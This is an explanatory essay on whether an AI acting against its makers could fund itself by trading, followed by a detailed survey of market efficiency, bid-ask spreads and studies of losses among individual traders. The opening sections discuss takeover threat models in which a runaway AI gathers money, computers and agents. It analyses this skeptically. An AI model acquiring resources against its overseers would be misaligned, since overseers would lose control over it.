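# Financial trading as a source of money for an AI: easy returns or costly ignorance

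## The claim that an AI could get rich by trading

Financial trading is buying and selling assets such as shares, bonds and currencies in the hope of profiting from price changes. It comes up in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence because an AI system that pursued its own goal against its makers' wishes would need money for computers to run on, people to do physical work and perhaps a company to act in its name. Trading looks like the natural way for software to get that money because it happens entirely on computers, an order takes a fraction of a second, and anyone with an account can take part.

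Giving software access to a brokerage account has become easy. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that customers of the brokerage Robinhood could choose between agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those agents work for the account's human owner. An AI working for itself would still need a person or a company to open the account, since brokers check who their customers are. It is still unclear whether a capable AI with little specialised knowledge of markets could make a lot of money quickly by trading, or whether it would lose more through ignorance than its intelligence earned.

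### Early versions of the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises as making money to spend on the takeover. (Stealing money falls under a different superpower, hacking.) An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This definition makes the claim about trading trivial, because an AI that can out-earn everyone else combined can presumably also out-trade them. The definition doesn't help with less capable systems, and economic productivity covers every kind of paid intellectual work, not just trading.

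In *The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay centred on trading, Tim Tyler wrote that a superintelligence may want to get rich quickly, and that trading shares is one way people do so. His example was James Simons, who by Tyler's figures earned about $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007, essentially by trading with computers. This shows that computer trading can be enormously profitable, but it is weak evidence about the odds, since Tyler chose Simons because he had succeeded. Tyler also describes trading as a continuous competition in which success depends on quickly spotting what others have missed, and he expects machines to take over from human traders gradually. An AI that started trading late in that process would have to compete with other machines.

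Holden Karnofsky's version of the claim doesn't require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies might have the skills of highly paid people, including quantitative traders, who work from statistical models. Karnofsky admitted that it is hard to say how fast they could make money in markets, but thought it "quite possible" that they would amass huge resources quickly. Running more copies helps less with trading than with work like programming, because once one copy has found an underpriced share, the others have to find different ones to add to the profit.

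The highest figure comes from a comment on *potential bottlenecks to taking over the world*, a short story about an AI and its owner. The commenter supposed that an artificial general intelligence could make 2% a day by anticipating other traders' moves. Over the roughly 252 trading days in a year, 2% a day multiplies an account by 147, so $10,000 becomes nearly $1.5 million after one year and about $32 billion after three. This growth has to stop eventually, and the disagreement is about how large the account could get first. The story's author thought such returns were possible for a small account and much harder for a large one.

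The opposing claim is that well-equipped rivals have already taken the easy profits, and that buying whatever is still underpriced pushes its price up until the profit is gone. A newcomer who trades without knowing what those rivals know will therefore earn no extra return and may lose all their money.

Not everyone who expects a great deal from AI accepts the claim that it could get rich by trading. In *The Last Invention of Man*, a story by the physicist Max Tegmark published in Nautilus, a team with a secret and rapidly improving AI first considers making a fortune on the stock market. They drop the idea, partly because new regulations limit what they can do with derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), but mainly because selling their own products would pay far more. By then their AI is doubling its money every eight hours by doing small online tasks,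 until the supply of tasks runs short at about $1 million a day. The AI in *potential bottlenecks* also starts by selling its work, because the stock market is "not that inefficient" and it has little money to begin with. Neither story is evidence about markets, and the second assumes an efficient market for the sake of the plot, though its author doesn't believe in one. They do raise the fair point that trading has to earn more than the other things a capable AI could sell, not just turn a profit.

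Starting capital matters more than the early versions of the claim allow. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* compares a runaway AI with an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund (a private investment fund that can borrow and bet on falling prices) with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. If the employee achieves twice the fund's yearly growth, catching up takes 13 years. This is true only if "twice" means that the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's, so that in a year when the fund grows by 10%, the employee's wealth must grow by 120%. If "twice" means 20% a year against 10%, catching up takes about 106 years. The essay also argues that cash is the wrong measure, because an employee who knows the fund's secret strategies takes a much larger part of its value, perhaps closer to 10%. If so, the employee is dangerous because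 of specialised knowledge of trading, which the AI in the original claim supposedly doesn't need.

The claim also depends on how much money counts as rich. One participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars by trading shares. Another replied that hedge-fund trading might earn an AI billions, but that it would have to buy and run companies to make more. An AI would need far less than either amount just to rent servers.

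### The basic terms in one example

A trader with $10,000 of savings buys 100 shares of company A at $100 each. This is a long position, which gains when the price rises. If the price is $112 a year later, the trader has made $1,200, or 12%.

A short position is a bet that a price will fall. The trader borrows 100 shares of another company, B, sells them at $100 each, and must later buy 100 shares to give back. If B has fallen to $90, buying them back costs $9,000 and the trader keeps $1,000, less a fee to the lender. The buyer of A can lose at most the $10,000 paid, but the short seller can lose more. If B rises to $300, the short seller has to spend $30,000 to return shares that brought in $10,000, and the loss is twice the trader's savings. Someone who holds A long and B short in equal amounts is roughly market-neutral. When the whole market falls, the loss on A and the gain on B roughly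 cancel, and the remaining gain or loss depends on how A does compared with B.

Leverage means holding positions larger than one's own capital, usually with borrowed money. Suppose the trader borrows $30,000 at 5% interest and buys 400 shares of A instead of 100. The same rise to $112 produces a gain of $4,800, and after $1,500 of interest the profit is $3,300, or 33% of the trader's own money.

Neither 12% nor 33% means much alone. The usual benchmark is an index fund, which holds a little of everything in the market and takes no skill to buy. Say that the index fund returned 10% over the year, while a risk-free deposit paid 4%. The trader beat the benchmark by two percentage points, but some of that may be pay for taking more risk. If A's shares tend to move 1.2 times as far as the market (finance writers call this number beta), then the return that the market and the risk would explain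 is

4% + 1.2 × (10% − 4%) = 11.2%.

Alpha is the remainder, here 0.8%. The leveraged position moves 4.8 times as far as the market, so the same formula gives 32.8%, and alpha shrinks to 0.2%. Leverage multiplied the original 0.8% by four, to 3.2%, but the trader borrowed three dollars for each of their own at a point above the risk-free rate, which cost 3 percentage points.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns, which measures how much they vary. Suppose the figures above are averages over many years, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15% for the index fund and 30% for A, since single shares vary more than the market does.

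| | Index fund | A, own money only | A, with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 10% | 12% | 33% |
| Return explained by market and risk | 10% | 11.2% | 32.8% |
| Alpha | 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Standard deviation | 15% | 30% | 120% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The position with the highest return has the worst Sharpe ratio. A screenshot of an account that is up 33% could come from a trader with almost no skill.

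### Three things "trading punishes ignorance" could mean

At its mildest, costly ignorance means that an ignorant trader makes no profit beyond the benchmark. Someone who buys shares at random and keeps them will, on average and before costs, get roughly the market's return. That does little harm to a person saving for retirement, but it nearly rules out trading for an AI that wants to get rich quickly. At 10% a year, $10,000 takes over 72 years to become $10 million.

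A second meaning is slow loss through costs. At any moment a share has two prices, a lower one at which a trader can sell immediately and a higher one at which a trader can buy immediately. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. If A's prices are $99.95 and $100.05, buying and immediately selling again costs about 0.1%. A trader who turns over the whole account once a day pays this 252 times a year and loses about 22% of the account, even without bad luck. To make money, the trader needs an edge, meaning an expected profit per trade before costs, of more than 0.1%, so a trader whose forecasts are better than chance can still lose money.

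The third is sudden ruin. With the leverage in the example, a 25% fall in A's price wipes out the whole $10,000 even before interest, and the lender will normally force a sale before then. If A's yearly returns follow a bell curve with the average and spread given above, a year that bad happens about one time in nine, and a trader who maintains the position for ten years has about a two-in-three chance of having at least one. The trader may be right about A's average return and still have no money left to benefit from it.

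Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others. Many people fail to beat an index fund without going bankrupt, and a strategy with real alpha can still end in ruin. An AI that trades a small account, rarely and without borrowing or shorting, is far more exposed to the first than to the other two, but it is also unlikely to get rich quickly.

### Four things a trader may not know

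Ignorance needs dividing up as well, because the gaps differ in what they cost and in whether thinking harder would close them.

One gap is in what traders know about an asset's worth. The discussion under *potential bottlenecks* gives the example of a drug company whose shares cost $10 and will cost $20 once the results of a clinical trial come out. A commenter imagined an AI that worked out the results early by identifying the patients from the data of Google, Facebook or the US National Security Agency. Such an AI would make money because it has data that other traders lack. A cleverer system without that data would value the shares at $10, like everybody else. Even the AI with the data could buy only as many shares as people would sell it between $10 and $20.

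Whether a trade makes money also depends on who is on the other side. The finance newsletter Capital Gains says a trading signal is generally a sign that another participant is making an error. Betting that a sudden price move will reverse, for instance, means trading with people who place large orders sloppily. Suppose a company's shares drop from $100 to $97 in ten minutes. If a pension fund is selling in a clumsy rush, the price will probably recover and the buyer at $97 will profit. If the seller has learned that the company's main product doesn't work, $97 is far too much. The price chart may look the same in both cases. Asking other traders is not much help either. Capital Gains contrasts a lawn-care forum, where strangers give earnest advice, with a market, which it likens to neighbours trying to mislead one another because only one of them can have the greenest grass.

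A trader may also not know what others hold and how they have financed it. In early 2021, members of the online forum WallStreetBets bought shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops. Richard Craib, founder of the hedge fund Numerai, explained why in the *Richard Craib* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Short sellers had sold a huge number of shares, which Craib believed was more than the company had available for public trading. If enough people bought at once, the price would rise and the short sellers would have to buy too, at very high prices, to close their positions. This is called a short squeeze. A hedge fund could be right that GameStop was a bad company and still lose heavily because of other people's positions. AI may increase this risk. Jonathan Hall, in the Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?*, argued that neural networks could in principle choose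 and carry out trading strategies for themselves, and warned that such "deep trading agents" might make markets more brittle and more highly correlated. If millions of customers choose between two companies' models, they could end up with similar holdings, though this isn't certain.

The last gap is in knowing how one's own software behaves. A program that doesn't register that its order went through may send it repeatedly and buy a thousand times what anyone intended. Knowing A's business doesn't prevent that. For an AI trader, the gap includes the AI itself, since it has to judge how good its forecasts are before it decides how much to bet on them. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, a blog post by titotal (2024), uses a toy model of a related problem, in which a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years they must prepare before attacking humanity. The right answer is ten, and the estimates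 are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. But the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because the AI that most underestimates the task attacks first. The model isn't about trading and its numbers are invented, but markets select in a similar way. The trader who pays the most for a share, or borrows the most to buy it, is often the one whose estimate is furthest off.

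## How competition removes easy profits

Even a trader whose estimate is right can earn only a limited amount from it, because buying an underpriced share raises its price. Suppose company C's shares cost $100 each and one trader learns, before anyone else, that they are worth $110. Every 10,000 shares the trader buys raise the price by $1. Buying is profitable until the price reaches $110, by which time the trader has bought 100,000 shares at an average of $105. They cost $10.5 million and are worth $11 million, so the trader has made $500,000. Nobody can make any more from the information, because the price now reflects it.

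The trader will probably get less than that, since other people watch the price too. If they guess after the first 40,000 shares that somebody knows something, they will stop selling below $110. The trader then has 40,000 shares bought at an average of $102, and a profit of $320,000.

Rivals reduce the profit further. Suppose there are no watchers, but several traders learn the news at the same moment. Together they still buy 100,000 shares and make $500,000, so two traders would get $250,000 each and ten would get $50,000 each. If each spent $100,000 on the research, five traders would break even, and six would each lose about $17,000.

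### What an efficient market is

In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama gave this idea its standard form. He called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and sorted tests of efficiency into weak, semi-strong and strong forms according to the type of information involved. Economists now use the same three names for markets.

| Form of efficiency | What prices already reflect | What therefore earns no extra return |
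|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | Looking for patterns in price charts |
| Semi-strong | All public information | Reading company reports and news as well |
| Strong | Private information too | Even knowing a trial's results before they come out |

Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third, though he called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis and didn't expect it to be literally true. He also held that disagreement among investors about what a share is worth doesn't make a market inefficient unless some investors' valuations are consistently more accurate than market prices. Anyone who expects an AI to get rich by trading on public information expects its valuations to be that accurate, in which case a market could be efficient relative to people but not relative to the AI.

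Markets can also be efficient to different degrees. Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib about James Simons's firm Renaissance, pointed out that a market could be mostly efficient and still give one firm steady profits if prices were often wrong, but only slightly and briefly.

Any test of market efficiency faces what Fama called the joint-hypothesis problem. In an efficient market, a share's return minus its fair return should average zero, whatever public information a trader uses to choose the share. But nobody can observe a fair return, so it has to come from a model, and every test of efficiency also tests that model.

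Company A from the earlier example returned 12%. The formula with beta, which economists call the capital asset pricing model, put its fair return at 11.2%, so A seems to have been underpriced. Suppose another model adds one percentage point because A is a small company whose shares are hard to sell in a crisis. That raises the fair return to 12.2%, which would make A slightly overpriced. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* uses the same model to explain that when the data contradict the pair of hypotheses, we can't tell from them whether the market or the model was wrong.

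This makes it hard to say whether a fund that beats its benchmark by one percentage point a year has found mispriced shares. The difficulty matters much less for the claim about AI, because no sensible model would give 2% a day as a fair return.

### Why some profit has to remain

If prices already reflected all information, traders could not profit from gathering it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this idea. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's payoff has one part that a trader can learn by paying a cost *c* and another part that nobody can know in advance. Informed traders pay the cost, while uninformed traders rely only on the price, which tends to be high when informed traders have good news. The price is an imperfect guide because the asset's supply also varies at random, so a high price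 may only mean that little is for sale.

As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it to those who didn't pay, and the advantage of being informed shrinks. Traders stop switching when the two groups are equally well off. At that point

(uncertainty of the uninformed) ÷ (uncertainty of the informed) = e^(2*ac*),

where uncertainty is the variance of the payoff given what each group knows, and *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, the uninformed are left with about 10.5% more uncertainty than the informed. If the information costs half as much, they are left with about 5% more. Cheaper information therefore makes prices more accurate, but while it costs anything, a gap has to remain.

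Without random variation in supply, the model has no stable outcome. The price would reveal everything the informed traders knew, so each of them could stop paying for information and do just as well. Once they had all stopped, the price would no longer reflect that information, and somebody could profit by paying for it again. Adding more randomness draws in more informed traders until the price is exactly as informative as before. An AI that hopes to profit from other people's careless trading should expect the same carelessness to attract rivals.

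So profits exist, but on average they roughly repay the cost of finding them. This assumes that everyone pays the same cost, which may not be true for AI. In the example of company C, there was room for five researchers who each spent $100,000. Suppose one of them is an AI that does the work for $10,000. All five make $100,000 before costs, and the AI keeps $90,000 of it. In this model, the AI's advantage lasts only while its rivals lack equally cheap AI. If they get it, the market has room for fifty researchers, who each make $10,000, just enough to cover their costs.

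*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) argues that as analysis gets cheaper, the main cost shifts to working out which findings are real. An investor whose language model tests 10,000 possible trading signals at the usual 5% threshold will find about 500 that pass by chance. The traders who profit are those who are good at identifying the real signals. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it gives a reason to doubt that the cost of useful information will fall as fast as the cost of analysis.

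### One investor's gain is another's shortfall

Another limit on profits follows from arithmetic, without assumptions about how people behave. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) divides the investors in a market into two groups. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its part of the market, as an index fund does, and everyone else is active. Passive investors earn the market's return before costs. Since the two groups together own the whole market, active investors must on average earn the same return before costs.

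If a $100 billion market returns 10%, its investors gain $10 billion. Passive investors who own $40 billion of the market get $4 billion, which leaves $6 billion, also a 10% return, for the active ones. If one active fund with $6 billion makes 20%, it gains $1.2 billion, and the other $54 billion of active money earns only 8.9%. Active investors also pay more for research and trading. If their costs are 1% a year and an index fund's are 0.1%, the average active dollar earns 9% and the average passive dollar 9.9%.

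The arithmetic limits what active investors can earn as a group, but it doesn't determine which of them win. Sharpe noted that professionals as a group could beat the market if amateurs did badly enough. An AI that doubled a $10,000 account would take too little from other investors for anyone to notice. But if the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's scenario came to manage most of the active money, they would mainly be winning money from one another.

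Pedersen (2018) objected in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that even passive investors have to trade. When a company joins an index, for example, index funds must buy its shares, and active investors who bought them earlier can sell at a higher price. Index funds also have to trade when companies issue new shares or buy back old ones. Active investors as a group can therefore beat passive ones, though Pedersen, who worked for the investment firm AQR, expected the gain to be modest. His correction is right, but a modest gain makes little difference to an AI that wants to make a lot of money quickly.

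### What happened to 97 published patterns

If competition removes profits, a profitable pattern should weaken once many traders know about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this on 97 characteristics that academic studies had linked to later share returns, such as a share's recent price rise or a company's debts. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that the original study favoured and shorting the opposite fifth. They compared the returns across three periods, using data up to 2013.

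| Period | Average length | Estimated monthly return | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After the data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.432% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.245% | 58% |

The middle period helps separate luck from trading as explanations for the decline. Researchers who test many characteristics will publish some that did well in their data only by luck. Those returns should fall as soon as the original data end, when few traders have heard of the pattern. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline in this period as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, because some traders may read a study before it comes out. They estimate that trading by people who learned of the pattern caused the further fall of 32 percentage points.

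Trading records support this reading. Before publication, short sellers were slightly more active in shares that a pattern marked as overpriced than in those it marked as underpriced, and this difference roughly tripled after publication. Cheaper trading could also have lowered returns over the same years, regardless of publication, but when McLean and Pontiff controlled for everything that affected all the patterns in a given month, the fall in returns was still 53%.

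The result also avoids part of the joint-hypothesis problem, because interpreting it doesn't require knowing the exact fair return. If a pattern's return were fair pay for a risk, learning about it would give investors no reason to change what they hold, so the return should survive publication. A large fall suggests that at least some of the return came from wrong prices.

The patterns still returned about 0.25% a month, or roughly 3% a year, before the costs of trading and of borrowing shares to short. The patterns an AI can learn from finance journals have therefore already lost more than half their return. New patterns could be more profitable until others find them too. One simple quantitative strategy kept becoming less profitable between 1995 and 2007, long after it had become known.

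### Whether AI has made prices more efficient

By the same reasoning, traders who use AI should push public information into prices faster. The clearest evidence comes from ChatGPT outages, because their timing is unrelated to company news. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study which found that share trading fell during outages, especially for companies with fresh news, and that prices moved in ways that suggested less informed trading. The study also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. The researchers could not tell what investors were using ChatGPT for, as Singapore Management University's account notes, so the lost trades may have depended on anything from summaries to outright recommendations.

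*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages and finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during them. In its theoretical model, language models improve prices at first, but people who use similar ones make similar mistakes, and beyond some level of adoption the mistakes outweigh the benefit. The outages are a better test of the early benefit than of the later harm, which concerns a market where far more people use language models.

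AI has also made money for some of its users. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared changes in returns at funds that did and didn't adopt generative AI. Hedge funds that adopted it earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year after adjusting for risk, while other kinds of fund gained nothing. The gains came partly from the hedge funds' AI staff, and the funds' use of AI also made prices more efficient. An extra 2 to 4 points is a lot of money for a large fund, but only $200 to $400 a year on a $10,000 account.

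Prices are still far from reflecting all public information. *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, removes from news text what was predictable from a company's characteristics. The remaining text predicts returns up to 18 months ahead, partly because investors react too little to bad news and to news about numbers. This is good evidence against the semi-strong form, and language models are good at the kind of reading it requires. But the record of the 97 patterns suggests that the returns from trading on this finding will shrink now that it is public.

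AI may make prices reflect public information better but private information worse. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) contrasts an investor who visits a supplier and discovers strong orders with one whose AI finds a subtle pattern in public reports. Both can move the price, but only the first adds a new fact. An investor whose AI has already inferred good sales from the reports will react less to a tip from the supplier, so less of the tip reaches the price. In Shimao's simulated market, prices revealed private news about 16% less precisely after advanced AI arrived and investors retrained their models. Investors with weak computers nevertheless learned more from prices, because prices now reflected analysis they couldn't do themselves.

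For an AI that wants to make money, the most important result is that having a better model becomes less valuable as competitors improve. In a simulation with neural networks, upgrading from a weak model to a strong one was worth 44% less once many competitors had upgraded, though the strong model kept more than half of its advantage. The 44% depends on the simulation's assumptions, but a much simpler comparison using real data points the same way. Across 58,807 quarterly results of American companies, adding market information such as the share price reduced a simple model's forecasting errors by 0.60% and a richer model's by only 0.14%, because the richer model already captured much of that information.

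### Wrong prices that don't pay

Fama doubted that people can identify bubbles in advance, so even if a share can trade for years at twice its worth, a trader may not know to short it. In an interview quoted by Econlib, he said that somebody is always calling prices too high, and that we celebrate those who turn out to be right and forget the rest.

A trader can know that a share is badly overpriced and still lose money, or make little, by shorting it. Suppose Company D's shares cost $100 but are worth $50, and a trader with $10,000 shorts 100 of them, expecting to make $5,000. If buyers push the price to $200 first, the trader loses $10,000 and has to close the position, even if the price falls to $50 a month later. If the price instead stays at $100 for two years before it falls, and borrowing the shares costs 20% of their value a year, the fees take $4,000 of the $5,000.

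Trading on slow reactions to news has a similar problem. Over 18 months, a share that gains an extra 2% from a slow reaction may also move by 30% in either direction for unrelated reasons. A trader can diversify across hundreds of such shares, but then pays the bid-ask spread on each one.

Across the 97 patterns, McLean and Pontiff found that returns after publication were higher where shares were small, costly to trade or prone to large price moves unrelated to the wider market. Traders had corrected prices least where doing so was most expensive or risky. A wrong price is therefore weak evidence of an easy profit, and a price that has been wrong for a long time may have stayed that way because correcting it costs too much.

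Greater intelligence doesn't lower the fee for borrowing a share or stop other people from buying it. An AI trading its own money would have one advantage over a fund manager, because it has no clients who might withdraw their money after a bad year, just before the price corrects. It could also buy only underpriced shares, without borrowing, so that no lender could force it to sell, but it might still wait years for the price to rise.

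## How uninformed traders lose money

The competition that makes prices hard to beat also protects people who know nothing. If informed traders have already pushed a share's price close to its worth, someone who has never heard of the company can buy it at the same fair price. An index fund buys shares across the market at these prices. Its owner can still lose money when the market falls, but so does everybody else, and knowing more about companies wouldn't have helped. In UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, the economist Brad Barber advises people with long-term goals to hold diversified, low-cost funds and avoid frequent trading.

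Uninformed traders who pay fair prices can still lose money, mainly by borrowing, owning only a few assets, or trading often. Borrowing can ruin even traders whose predictions are right. The harm from owning only a few assets is harder to notice. Suppose an index fund and a randomly chosen share both return 10% a year on average, with standard deviations of 15% and 30% as in the earlier example. After 20 years, $10,000 grows to an average of about $67,000 in either one. But the share's average includes a few enormous gains that most owners don't get. If returns follow the lognormal distribution that finance models usually assume, the median owner of the fund ends up with about $56,000 and the median owner of the share with about $33,000.

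Frequent trading is worse because it also lowers the average return, partly through fees and partly because some of the people on the other side of the trades know more.

### The price of trading with people who know more

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that better-informed traders create a bid-ask spread even if the dealer has no running costs and makes no profit. In their model, the dealer sets an ask price for buyers and a lower bid price for sellers, and traders arrive one at a time. A fixed fraction of the traders are informed, and competition forces the dealer to set prices that give an expected profit of zero on every trade (*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, 2022).

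Suppose an asset is worth either 110 or 90, with equal probability. Twenty percent of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth 110 and sell if it is worth 90. The other 80% buy or sell at random, perhaps because they have savings to invest or bills to pay. The dealer doesn't know what the asset is worth and can't tell which traders do.

Without informed traders, the dealer could buy and sell at 100. With them, an order to buy is mildly good news about the asset. If it is worth 110, all the informed traders and half of the others want to buy, so the chance that the next order is a purchase is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it is worth 90, only the uninformed ever buy, and the chance is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the asset is worth 110, given that someone wants to buy it, is

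(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

An asset that somebody has just asked to buy is therefore worth 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102 on average, so the dealer has to charge 102 to break even. The same reasoning gives a bid of 98.

An uninformed buyer pays 102 for something that is worth 100 on average, and an uninformed seller gets 98 for it, so each loses 2 per trade. An informed trader gains 8 by buying at 102 what is worth 110 or selling at 98 what is worth 90. In 100 trades, 80 uninformed traders lose a total of 160 and 20 informed traders gain 160, so the dealer passes the money along without keeping any. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, use the term "adverse-selection component" for the part of the spread that covers the dealer's losses to informed traders. Real dealers also need the spread to cover their running costs.

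With these numbers, an uninformed trader's loss per trade is 10 times the fraction of traders who are informed. If half are informed, the dealer asks 105 and bids 95, and uninformed traders lose 5 per trade.

In this example, an AI has to be right more than 60% of the time to make a profit. If it is right 55% of the time, the assets it buys are worth 0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 90 = 101 on average, but it pays 102 for them. It loses 1 per trade even though it knows more than most of the market. It also has to act early, because the dealer learns from each order. The ask rises from 102 to about 103.8 after one purchase and to about 107.7 after four in a row. At that price, even a trader who is certain that the asset is worth 110 gains only 2.3.

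A single uninformed trade is close to a coin toss. The buyer at 102 gains 8 half the time and loses 12 the other half, for an average loss of 2. After 100 such trades, each in a new asset, about 97% of uninformed traders have lost money overall. Someone who buys once and holds the asset for thirty years pays that average of 2 only once.

### Races to be first

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, some traders know things that others don't. But a trader can also lose to someone who has exactly the same information and acts on it slightly sooner. Suppose a trader in London is offering a share for £10.00 when American share prices jump, making the London share worth £10.01. Everyone with a data feed can see this. The trader tries to cancel the offer, while others try to buy before the cancellation arrives. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the trader loses a penny if a buyer's order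 arrives first.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often this happens. Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, so they obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in 2015, including attempts to buy or cancel that came too late. They looked for moments when several traders went after the same price at almost the same time and at least one failed.

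Each of the 100 largest companies had 537 such races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of trading in those companies' shares, and six firms won 82% of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race, and is based on the assumption that other countries' markets work as London's did over nine weeks.

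Thinking harder doesn't help much in these races because the price jump is obvious to everyone, and a language model takes thousands of times longer to produce a sentence than the races last. A capable AI could write a fast program instead, but the program would have to compete with firms that own microwave links between cities and rent space for their machines beside the exchange's. Competing with them takes contracts and money, and the AI is presumably trading because it needs money.

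An AI that stays out of the races still pays something for them, because whoever posts prices has to charge enough to cover losses to faster traders. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this costs everyone else about 0.005% of the value of each trade. That is 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase, so they think ordinary households needn't worry about it. Someone who bought and sold $10,000 of shares every trading day would pay about $250 a year.

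### What happens to people who trade often

Some of the best evidence on how individual investors fare comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange gave researchers every investor's complete trading records. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) found that trading cost individuals a combined 3.8 percentage points of return a year in the late 1990s, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year. Almost all the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade immediately, like the uninformed orders in the dealer example.

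These figures cover everyone, including people who traded once or twice. Three other studies cover people who traded a lot or traded derivatives, where small price moves cause large gains and losses.

| | Taiwan, shares | Brazil, share-index futures | India, futures and options on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | About 277,000 active day traders in an average year | 1,551 people who day traded on more than 300 days | 7.86 million individuals, about 90% of all who traded |
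| When | 1992–2006 | Started in 2013–2015 | April 2025–March 2026 |
| Lost money after costs | About 80% in a given year | 97% | 87.7% |
| Did well | Under 1% of all day traders made reliable profits | 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage, 0.5% more than a new bank teller | About 0.2% made over a million rupees in two years |

Day traders buy and sell the same asset on the same day. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) tests whether the 20% of active day traders in Taiwan who made money were skilled or lucky. It ranks day traders by one year's returns and checks how each group did the next year. The top 500 went on to earn 0.379% a day after costs, so they were not just lucky. But only about the top 4,000, out of some 450,000 people who day traded in an average year, went on to make reliable profits. Traders with a record of losses kept losing, at 0.289%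 a day. These figures assume the lowest commissions available, so most of the losing traders probably did worse.

*Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2020) followed everyone who took up day trading in Brazil's share-index futures over three years. According to CXO Advisory's summary, 19,646 people did so, and only 1,551 lasted more than 300 sessions. The 97% loss figure is for those 1,551. The rest probably did no better, since people who are making money have little reason to stop. The most successful trader made $310 a day on average in an earlier version of the paper, with a standard deviation of $2,560, so on an ordinary bad day this trader would have lost more than $2,000.

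The Indian figures come from the country's securities regulator, SEBI. Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, used brokers' records of what each client gained, lost and paid in costs. Over the two years to March 2026, 91% of individuals lost money. About one trader in 500 made more than a million rupees in that time, which is a bit more than $5,000 a year.

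The share of losers makes options trading look worse than it is. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, and often expires worthless. If an option has a one-in-ten chance of paying ten times its price, 90% of its buyers will lose money even though the bet is fair. Futures don't have such lopsided payoffs, and 66% of India's futures traders lost money, compared with 87.7% of its options traders. Some of the futures losses came from a falling market, since individuals mostly bet on rising prices and Indian shares fell by about 15% in the last quarter of the period.

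India's individual traders lost about 720 billion rupees in one year before any costs. If the options had been fair bets, the few big winners would have roughly balanced the many small losers. Firms trading with their own money gained about 445 billion rupees, and foreign investors gained about 139 billion. Individuals lost money on options in almost every quarter, whether the market rose or fell.

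Options traders who traded more were more likely to lose money. Excluding people who had barely traded, the share who lost over the two years rose from about 86% among the least active to 95% among the most active. This is what one would expect if each trade has a small expected loss, because good luck is less likely to offset the losses over many trades. Patankar and Rath also list results from other countries, including regulators' estimates that 74–89% of European accounts trading contracts for difference (leveraged bets on price moves) and about two-thirds of American accounts trading currencies lose money. They warn against comparing these rates directly, because the products and periods differ.

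### How much of this an AI would avoid

People trade badly because they get bored, want to win back their losses, and overrate themselves. An AI might not share these tendencies, but it could still lose money to commissions and to traders who know more. It therefore matters how much of people's losses comes from temperament.

The high share of losers doesn't show that psychology causes the losses, because traders without emotions can also fail at a very high rate. In the dealer example, uninformed traders buy or sell at random, and about 97% of them are behind after 100 trades. Chague and colleagues found the same percentage, but the match is a coincidence.

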